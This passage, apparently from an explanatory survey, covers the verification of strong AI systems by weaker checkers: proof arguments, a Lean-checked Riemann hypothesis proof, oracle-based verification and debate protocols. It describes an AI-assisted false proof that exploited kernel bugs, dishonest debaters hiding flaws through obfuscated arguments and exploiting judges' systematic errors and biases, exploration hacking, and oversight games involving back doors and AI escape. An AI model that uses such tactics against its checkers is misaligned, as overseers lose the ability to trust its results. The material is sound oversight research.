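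Arguments are protocols whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Joe Kilian's 1992 argument can handle long sequential computations too. The prover writes a proof in a redundant format, in which a mistake anywhere affects many places. It then applies a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. No one can feasibly find two inputs for which this function gives the same output. The prover hashes the entries of the proof in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left, which it sends to the verifier. This string commits the prover to the whole proof. When the verifier asks for a few random entries, the prover sends each one with the hashes that link it to the final string. For a proof with a million entries, each requested entry needs about 20 hashes.

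A prover that could find two inputs with the same hash could swap entries after learning which ones the verifier requested. The verifier therefore has to assume that the prover isn't strong enough to do this, which may be hard to judge when the prover is an AI system that reasons better than anyone who designed the protocol. In return, arguments are short and fast, and Chen and colleagues note that they are already widely used in practice. Silvio Micali showed how to remove the back-and-forth, so that a prover can publish a single short proof for anyone to check.

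### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In the oldest kind of proof, the prover writes out every step and the verifier checks them all, without interaction or randomness. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead.

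The next day, the Lean developers and the maintainers of its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The check is quick and requires no knowledge of number theory. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes and that one independent checker, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

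Readers can accept this result without trusting Claude or Alpöge, as long as they trust that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the checker accepts only valid proofs.

The two-line statement is that if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It was in Mathlib before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes, so the prover had no chance to alter it to suit the proof. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

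In other cases, the formal statement itself is harder to trust. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but not as a theorem. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met no one who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed it did.

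The checker can fail too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Both Lean and nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing test in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs. The proof also relied on an unrelated bug in nanoda, which was running a week-old version. Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

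Paulson (2026) concludes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that independent checkers add little, and knows of no case where one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura views them more favorably because the false proof needed two different bugs, and nanoda caught all the other kernel bugs that an AI system found soon afterward. An up-to-date second checker seems well worth having, but a strong prover can search for weaknesses in both the kernel and the second checker, so a proof that passes both is weaker evidence than it would be if errors arose by chance.

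Lean's developers responded with checkers that are themselves verified. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that a certain set theory is consistent. The proof needs an assumption of this kind for the same reason that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked Claude's proof, so anyone who relies on con-leche still relies partly on that kernel, as well as on the compiler and the hardware. Con-leche and its Rust translation, which guards against compiler bugs, both accepted the Riemann proof.

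The versions of these two checkers that came with Lean could not process the Riemann proof because they didn't support one type of definition it uses. This was a failure of completeness, because the checkers did not accept a valid proof, but it did not affect soundness. Updated versions accepted the proof.

When a checker accepts a proof, the weak party learns that the theorem is true but not why. Rubinstein's (2026) 265-page draft guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reduces the result to thirteen simpler-looking claims and leaves the proofs of all thirteen to the Lean code.

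### Human judgment as an oracle

Lean can check a proof because exact rules determine which steps are valid. Chen and colleagues consider a model that writes a long legal contract, which is correct only if a competent person would approve each passage. No formula exists for that person's judgment, so theorists represent it as an oracle, a source of answers that the prover and verifier can both query but whose inner workings neither can inspect. A laboratory test or a database can also be an oracle. To save the person's time, the verifier should make far fewer queries than the full computation would take.

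A theorem relativizes if it remains true when everyone has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and the sum-check example shows where the trouble lies. Suppose the values 0, 1, 2 and 6 are a person's ratings of four passages, numbered (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The verifier's last step is to calculate g(10, 5), but there is no passage (10, 5) to ask about. The verifier can work the value out from the ratings:

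g(10, 5) = 36·g(0, 0) − 45·g(0, 1) − 40·g(1, 0) + 50·g(1, 1)

This gives 175 as before, but it takes all four ratings. With a million passages, the verifier would need a million ratings and would save no work.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no cleverer protocol solves the problem in general. The proof uses an oracle whose answers are random but fixed. For any time limit *t*, there are computations of *t* steps that no protocol can verify if the number of queries the verifier makes to the oracle grows more slowly than *t*. This holds even if the prover and verifier interact at length and the protocol only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

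A contract with 1,000 clauses, acceptable only if every clause is, illustrates the reason:

1. Suppose all the clauses are good. By completeness, the verifier accepts an honest prover's claim that the contract is acceptable.
2. Now suppose one clause, chosen at random, is bad. A dishonest prover behaves exactly as the honest one would if that clause were good.
3. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking the oracle about that clause. If it asks about 50 clauses, it does so with a probability of at most 5%.
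4. It therefore accepts the false claim at least 95% of the time.

The dishonest prover needs no special ability, because it follows the honest procedure and changes only one answer. Debate addresses this problem by adding a second prover with an incentive to point out the bad clause. Chen and colleagues instead keep a single prover and restrict the computation or the oracle.

### Spot checks for robust computations

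Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes which questions come later, those later answers don't count as wrong as long as they are correct for the new questions. Their simplest protocol for such computations is an argument:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and commits to the list with a hash tree like Kilian's.
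2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a list that matches the commitment and leads to the claimed result. The oracle plays no part in this step, because the answers are now just entries in a list.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.
4. The verifier accepts if the proof is valid and every answer matches.

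If at most a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong, the result is still right because the computation tolerates that many errors. If more are wrong, the chance that 2/ε random checks miss them all is at most 1/e², about 14%. With ε at 5%, the verifier needs 40 checks, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. About 270 checks reduce the chance of missing the errors to one in a million.

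Hash trees give no protection against a prover with unlimited computing power. For that case, Chen and colleagues give another protocol, which uses a number of queries roughly proportional to *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of stages in the questioning. The questions at each stage may depend on answers from earlier stages. The verifier's computing time also grows with the total number of oracle calls, so the verifier needs a lot of time to get this stronger guarantee for long computations.

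### Oracles that follow a polynomial

The verifier needs only one query if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial and the oracle will evaluate that polynomial at any point, including points like (10, 5) that don't correspond to real questions. In that case, the computation doesn't have to be robust.

The prover encodes its list of questions as one polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second and so on. It encodes the answers as another polynomial F. After the prover has committed to both, the verifier picks a random number *u*, learns G(*u*) and F(*u*), and asks the oracle whether F(*u*) is the right answer to G(*u*). If even one answer in a million is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the check catches the error for almost every *u*, as in the sum-check protocol.

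People can't serve as such an oracle, because a question like (10, 5) means nothing to them. A database could serve as one in principle, since a standard construction extends any table of data to a polynomial. But someone the verifier trusts has to evaluate that polynomial, and each value may depend on every entry in the table, as g(10, 5) depended on all four ratings. Chen and colleagues present the result as a step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could imitate.

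### How realistic the robustness assumption is

Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgment ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. They add that designers could often make a task robust through redundancy, by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

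The argument works for overall assessments but not for tasks that a single flaw can ruin, which include many safety questions. One bad clause can make a contract worthless, and one hidden back door can make a program dangerous. In the contract with 1,000 clauses, changing one answer changes the result, so ε has to be below 0.1%. The protocol then requires more than 2,000 checks, which is more work than reading the whole contract.

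Simple redundancy doesn't help here either. Suppose five people judge each clause and the majority decides. There are now 5,000 answers, and a dishonest prover can hide a bad clause by changing three of them, or 0.06%, so the verifier would have to check more than 3,300. Majority voting corrects random mistakes, but a dishonest prover can put all its lies on the bad clause. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy into a theorem.

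Robustness is plausible when many answers each contribute a little to the result. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) applies the condition to each claim separately, which makes it easier to meet. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a question, 400 say yes, and the prover claims a majority for yes. The prover would have to change at least 101 answers, so about 20 checks give the verifier the usual protection. If the true count were 500, one change would be enough. The verifier could instead poll a random sample of voters without a prover, but this would take on the order of 100 queries. The prover is more useful when each question depends on earlier answers, because the verifier then can't tell what to ask without doing the whole computation.

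The model also treats the oracle as a fixed function, but people may answer the same question differently on different days. If a person repeats an earlier answer 95% of the time, an honest prover has only a 13% chance of passing 40 checks. To accept honest provers reliably, the verifier would have to tolerate some mismatches, and it would then need more checks to distinguish inconsistent answers from lies. The checks also can't detect errors that people make every time. If a misleading passage fools every reader, the prover's list agrees with the oracle, and the verifier accepts a bad result.

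No one has yet shown which real oversight tasks are robust, and Chen and colleagues suggest studying this experimentally. They also point out that their verifier has a complete description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. People who ask an AI system to do something they don't know how to do don't have such a description.

### Answers with signatures

If a computation isn't robust, the oracle can sign its answers. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Goldwasser and Kalai show that a prover with signed answers can give a short proof of the entire computation, which anyone can check without querying the oracle. The dishonest prover in the contract example would fail, because it has no signed statement that the bad clause is good.

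Signatures also allow public checking. Goldwasser and Kalai give a non-interactive version of the spot-check protocol for robust computations, but the verifier needs a secret key that hides which answers it will check. They prove that if the public setup information is short, a check that anyone can repeat without secrets or coin tosses cannot work with few queries, even for a plain majority vote.

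The prover may have reasons not to trust the verifier. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) describe an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to assess fitness to work at heights. The employer should learn the conclusion but not the records. A physician acts as the oracle and answers questions about the records, so a verifier that repeats some of those questions learns private facts. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signed answers from the oracle, some computations have no protocol that keeps the data secret, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself, and that adding a second prover doesn't help. If the physician signs each answer, the prover can show that validly signed answers support the conclusion without revealing the answers.

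The verifier then has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key safe. The physician also has to answer every question in the computation. With spot checks, a model that accurately predicts the physician's answers could fill in the list itself, and the physician would answer only the checked questions.

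## What theory says about debate between two strong systems

A single prover can hide one bad clause in a contract of 1,000 clauses because the verifier has time to check only a few. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second strong prover that wins by showing that the first is wrong. Suppose the first prover, Alice, claims that every clause is good. The second, Bob, names one that he says is bad, and a human judge reads only that clause. Bob wins if it is bad, and Alice wins otherwise. The judge can then settle the question with one judgment instead of 1,000, provided that Bob can find the bad clause.

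Reasoning strength again means computing power. In the 2018 model, the judge must finish in polynomial time, while the debaters have unlimited time. Completeness now means that if Alice's claim is true, she can win whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if her claim is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does.

### Settling a sum in ten halvings

Suppose Alice says that 1,024 invoices add up to $51,300, but the true total is $51,200. The judge has time to look at one invoice.

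1. Alice states one total for the first 512 invoices and another for the last 512. The judge checks that they add up to $51,300.
2. The true totals are $25,000 and $26,200, so at least one of Alice's must be wrong. She might say $25,000 and $26,300.
3. Bob picks a half whose total is wrong, here the last 512. Alice then has to divide $26,300 between two groups of 256.
4. After ten halvings, one invoice is left. Alice says it is for $140, the judge sees that it is for $40, and Bob wins.

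Alice could spread the error over many invoices, but whenever a total is wrong, at least one of its two halves is wrong too, so Bob can always pick a wrong half. If Alice's total is right, she can give correct totals at every step, and Bob cannot reach a wrong one. The possible disputes form a tree with 1,024 invoices at its ends, but the debaters follow only one path through it, so the judge does ten additions and looks at one invoice.

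Bob has to know which half contains the error. If he can't add up the invoices and only one is wrong, picking halves at random will lead him to it in only one debate out of 1,024.

### Why debate can decide everything in PSPACE

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debates of polynomial length can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, those that a computer can solve with moderate memory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, sketch the main part of the proof, which also works by halving:

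1. A computation with moderate memory may run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but a complete description of the computer's state at any one moment is short.
2. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps. She writes down the state that she says it reaches halfway.
3. If her claim is false, she must be wrong about the first half of the computation or about the second. Bob picks a half that is wrong.
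4. After 100 halvings, they disagree about a single step from one state to the next, which the judge can check.

Debate cannot decide anything outside PSPACE, because a computer with moderate memory can work out who wins if both sides play perfectly.

A single prover can already handle the same class of problems without Bob. But Bob helps when the computation depends on an oracle, such as human judgment. Chen and colleagues point out that the debate theorem still holds in that case, while the single-prover theorem does not. In the earlier example of four rated passages, the sum-check verifier needed a rating for a passage that did not exist. In a debate about the same sum, two halvings lead to one real passage, and the judge asks the person to rate only that passage.

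### How many queries a debate needs

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be certain of the answer. These bits can come from the problem or from the debaters' messages, which may be very long.

The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of logic gates solves the problem, and each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, the gate's output and its two inputs. In a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the number has 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

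Debaters can apply the same technique to the judge's work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. For every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads therefore grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a converse, that any problem a judge can decide by reading so few bits is in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class that allows the computer a fixed hint for each length of input.

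A judge needs at least 20 queries for any problem a million bits long whose answer depends on every bit, because a judge who reads fewer bits cannot reach all million positions. The number that is certain to be enough depends on the size of the judge's calculation. If the calculation takes a trillion gates, 43 queries are enough with cross-examination, which is still very few.

Each of these queries reads one bit, and most read only the number that Bob gives, so they are not equivalent to human judgments. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know the judge's program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters are weaker, when the judge is as opaque as a language model, or when the answer depends on human values.

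### Doubly efficient debate

No real AI system can carry out 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so an honest Bob might not know which half of such a computation is wrong. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2024 with doubly efficient debate, in which the honest side must be able to win in polynomial time however much computing power its opponent has.

Alice writes out the complete argument, including every human judgment it relies on. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because her argument must contain a wrong step and Bob can find it by repeating the work. If Alice is honest, a dishonest Bob has no wrong step to point to.

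The drawback is that someone has to write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a program and would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, where the debaters break a claim into smaller claims and pursue one of them, the system would explain only the parts that its opponent questioned.

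An argument with ten levels, in which each claim rests on ten others, has ten billion claims at the bottom. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that doubly efficient debate reduces the judge's part to a single query, but that the debaters still have to work through the entire tree of claims.

### Arguments with a flaw that no one can find

Recursive debate avoids that work but has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can tell which one is false. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after experiments at OpenAI with human debaters. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that dishonest debaters in those experiments could also win by using ambiguous language.

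Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. A standard method, the Miller–Rabin test, quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice argues as follows:

1. If the number were not prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root.
2. She divides the range up to the square root into two intervals and claims that neither contains a factor.
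3. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and no one knows a fast way to do that. He has to guess.
4. Alice divides the interval he picks in the same way, and they continue until one possible factor is left for the judge to test.

Bob would have to make about 1,000 correct guesses in a row. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she doesn't need to be any stronger than Bob to win.

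The judge can't just believe Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument, including a correct one. In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test, but debate is meant for questions the judge has no quick way to answer.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice chooses which one to pursue. The protocol works like this:

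1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the original claim is true. Alice gets a small reward that is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favors her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim itself.
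4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in the same proportion.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it with higher stakes.
6. At the last level, the judge answers the question directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer.

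For example, suppose Bob first gives a claim a probability of 80%, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 50%. If Alice said that 80% was too high, she wins an average of 0.3 times the stake from Bob.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of the 600-digit number into ten intervals and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. Bob replies that exactly one of the claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the debate ended there and Alice bet that 90% was too low for one of the claims, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 one time in ten. On average she would gain nothing, even though Bob doesn't know which interval contains the factor.

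#### The stability assumption

The same reply can defeat a correct argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the claim depends on all of them. A dishonest Bob can again say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice can win very little from him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to use a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument with ten essential subclaims has ρ = 10, since a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

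An argument from many studies can be much more stable. Suppose a claim is true if most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of the studies do. About a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is about 4 regardless of how many studies there are.

The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. The 2026 revision corrects both.

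#### What the theorem guarantees

According to the corrected theorem, if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the debate, however strong Bob is. Stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so when Bob's estimates finally conflict with each other or with the judge, an honest Alice gains more than she lost earlier.

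For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to the fraction of questions she answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a margin η. If η is small enough, Alice can earn the full reward only by being right almost every time. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated, so an honest Bob doesn't need the stability assumption. The protocol errs toward rejecting correct but unstable arguments rather than accepting false ones.

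Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

They describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but the bound they prove on how many times Bob may have to run Alice's program can be very large. It grows in proportion to 2^(3*q*)/η². With ten subclaims at each step, 2^(3*q*) is about a billion. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, η must be below 1/4,096, so 1/η² is more than 16 million. The bound is reasonable only for arguments with few subclaims and few levels.

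The proof also doesn't provide a way to build Bob. It starts with arbitrary probabilities and corrects them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, until she no longer can. These corrections require the true answers, which no one has. The proof shows that a good enough Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him.

### Penalizing fragile arguments

Li and colleagues use the same stability condition in a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how many errors it would take to change the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The judge decides the last subclaim.

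Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim, a majority. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of picking a paper that doesn't support the claim. If Alice had said that only 50 did, a single mistake could have changed the result, and Bob could have rejected her argument for that reason alone.

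A debate with five such levels catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4⁵, or one in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 3,000 times raises that probability to 95%. That is still far fewer debates than the roughly 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of the full tree.

Prover-estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's. Under the newer protocol, the guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more stable.

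They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle. When every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together must make on the order of ρ^*d* queries to the oracle. This limit also applies to doubly efficient debate because, although the judge needs only one query, Bob must know the human answers to all the other questions. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgment works or exploit limits on Alice's computing power.

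### When the debaters are unequal

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AI systems with the same abilities. The theorems require less than that, but each requires something of the honest debater:

| Protocol and honest side | What the honest debater must be able to do | Opponent's computing power | Condition on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 debate, either side | Solve the whole problem, and so tell which part is wrong | Unlimited | None |
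| Doubly efficient debate, either side | Work through every step in polynomial time | Unlimited | Short enough to write out in full |
| Prover-estimator debate, Alice | Answer every subclaim | Unlimited | Stable |
| Prover-estimator debate, Bob | Compute more than Alice, up to the bound above | Limited | None |
| Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice | Answer every subclaim | Unlimited | Not too sensitive to errors |
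| Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob | Measure sensitivity and pick subclaims at random | Unlimited | None |

Equal strength is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can be much weaker than Alice because he never has to know whether a subclaim is true. But Alice could win the argument about the 600-digit number even if Bob were as strong as she is.

The judge can be far weaker than both debaters but must answer the final question correctly. In the recursive protocols, the judge or another person must also be able to see that settling the subclaims would settle the claim.

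None of these theorems covers differences in persuasiveness. In the models, the human answers a question the same way regardless of who asks it or how well they argue, so an eloquent debater has no advantage. A real judge might give a different answer after hearing a skillful speech.

### When neither debater is truthful

A false claim can win a debate if both sides play badly. If Alice falsely claims that the invoices total $51,300 and Bob picks a half whose total is correct, Alice can win. The usual reply is that the reward discourages this, because Bob would have won by picking the half with the incorrect total. Training him to win should therefore teach him to expose Alice's errors, even if he has no interest in the truth.

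Chen and colleagues note that Irving, Christiano and Amodei made this reply conditional on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Obfuscated arguments show that it sometimes isn't. The later protocols restore the honest side's advantage for stable arguments, but only if training finds the strategies that the theorems describe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists this among its key assumptions. Meeting it requires solving exploration hacking, in which debaters never learn certain strategies because they don't try them during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI should focus on learning, since knowing which answers an ideal debate could certify is not enough.

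Honest debaters can also do harm that a debate about correctness doesn't address. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that they can reveal information that should stay private, even when they follow the rules.

### When the judge makes systematic errors

Debate makes a judge's rare mistakes matter more because the debaters can choose which question the judge answers. Suppose the judge would misread one of the 1,024 invoices, reading $40 as $140. A dishonest Alice claims a total of $51,300 and puts the whole error on that invoice. All her other figures are correct, so an honest Bob has to follow the error down to that invoice, and Alice wins when the judge misreads it. If Alice is honest, a dishonest Bob can lead the debate to the same invoice and win. So a judge that reads 99.9% of the invoices correctly can still wrongly decide every debate about their total.

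Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) call this kind of exploitation judge hacking. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the three researchers show how a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. A judge therefore has to be reliable on every question a debater could lead it to, not just accurate on average.

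Exposing a flaw also helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which, in some debates, one debater used an argument designed to exploit a cognitive bias. Judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases.

Voudouris and his co-authors suggest using a jury. If five judges each make a mistake 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the same misleading passage fools all five, the vote is no better than a single judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors favor diverse juries for this reason.

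In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests changing the debate itself. He separates the full procedure, which would settle a question if anyone had time to carry it out, from the debate, which lets people skip most of that procedure. Designers can then try to make the full procedure tolerate some wrong human answers. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how to decide what error rate to assume.

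The choice matters even for stable arguments. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that the human answer to each final question is correct. If the judge instead gets one final question in 1,000 wrong at random, an honest Alice in the five-level example would lose about one debate in 1,000. The theorem guarantees only that a dishonest Alice loses at least one in 1,024, so even after thousands of debates the judge might be unable to tell the two apart.

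## Experiments with weak judges and strong debaters

The theorems on debate assume a judge that answers the last question correctly. To test real judges, researchers use questions whose answers they already know. A strong model argues, a weaker model or a person decides, and the researchers count how often the decision is right. In most of these debates, the debaters exchange a few short speeches and the judge reads all of them, instead of following one branch of an argument down to a single fact.

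Experimenters usually compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answers alone and its accuracy under consultancy, where one model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI systems are usually in the position of a consultancy judge, because they have to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

Consultancy is often an easy condition to beat. In many experiments, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that believes everything scores 50%. If the consultant could choose its answer and chose correctly 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80%. This arrangement, called open consultancy, is closer to how people get advice from AI.

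### Early results with hidden texts

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had the full story, and each defended one of two answers for three rounds. A tool marked their quotations as verified if the words really occurred in the story. Debate gave the best results:

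| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Being assigned the right answer helped skilled debaters more than clumsy ones. When human judges still chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations.

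These judges lacked information, but they were not necessarily worse at reasoning than the debaters. They also depended on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is correct.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all of them. It clearly beat the judge working alone only on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, and there it did not beat letting the judge read the text. On the other tasks, it helped weaker judges a little or not at all.

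In other experiments, the strong model chose which answer to defend. When it argued without an opponent, a setup called open consultancy, judges were just as likely to believe it when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### How success changes with the capability gap

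In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) matched models of different ability against each other in four games. In each, an overseer tries to detect or prevent another player's misbehavior. In debate, the overseer is the judge and wins by picking the correct side. In the other three, it looks for a back door hidden in a program, tries to identify the killer in the party game Mafia, or tries to prevent a fictional AI system from escaping in a role-play.

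The researchers gave each model a chess-style rating for each role in each game. A player rated 400 points above its opponent should win 10 games out of 11. They related these ratings to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better.

They used the fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model with a general rating 400 points higher. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Even with the best number of steps, the overseer would succeed only 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in the back-door game and 9.4% in the role-play.

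The 51.7% estimate for debate is close to no oversight, since a judge that picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. The figures are also extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets.

The trends within the tested range are more encouraging for debate. On three of the four datasets, more capable judges were right more often, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the back-door game, however, more capable attackers succeeded more often because more of their back doors worked. The overseers detected working back doors about as often regardless of which model had written them.

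### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) could see everything the debaters saw. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend a position it thought was false. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

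The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule behind example grids and apply it to a new grid. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is about 41%.

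They tested five pairs of models:

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
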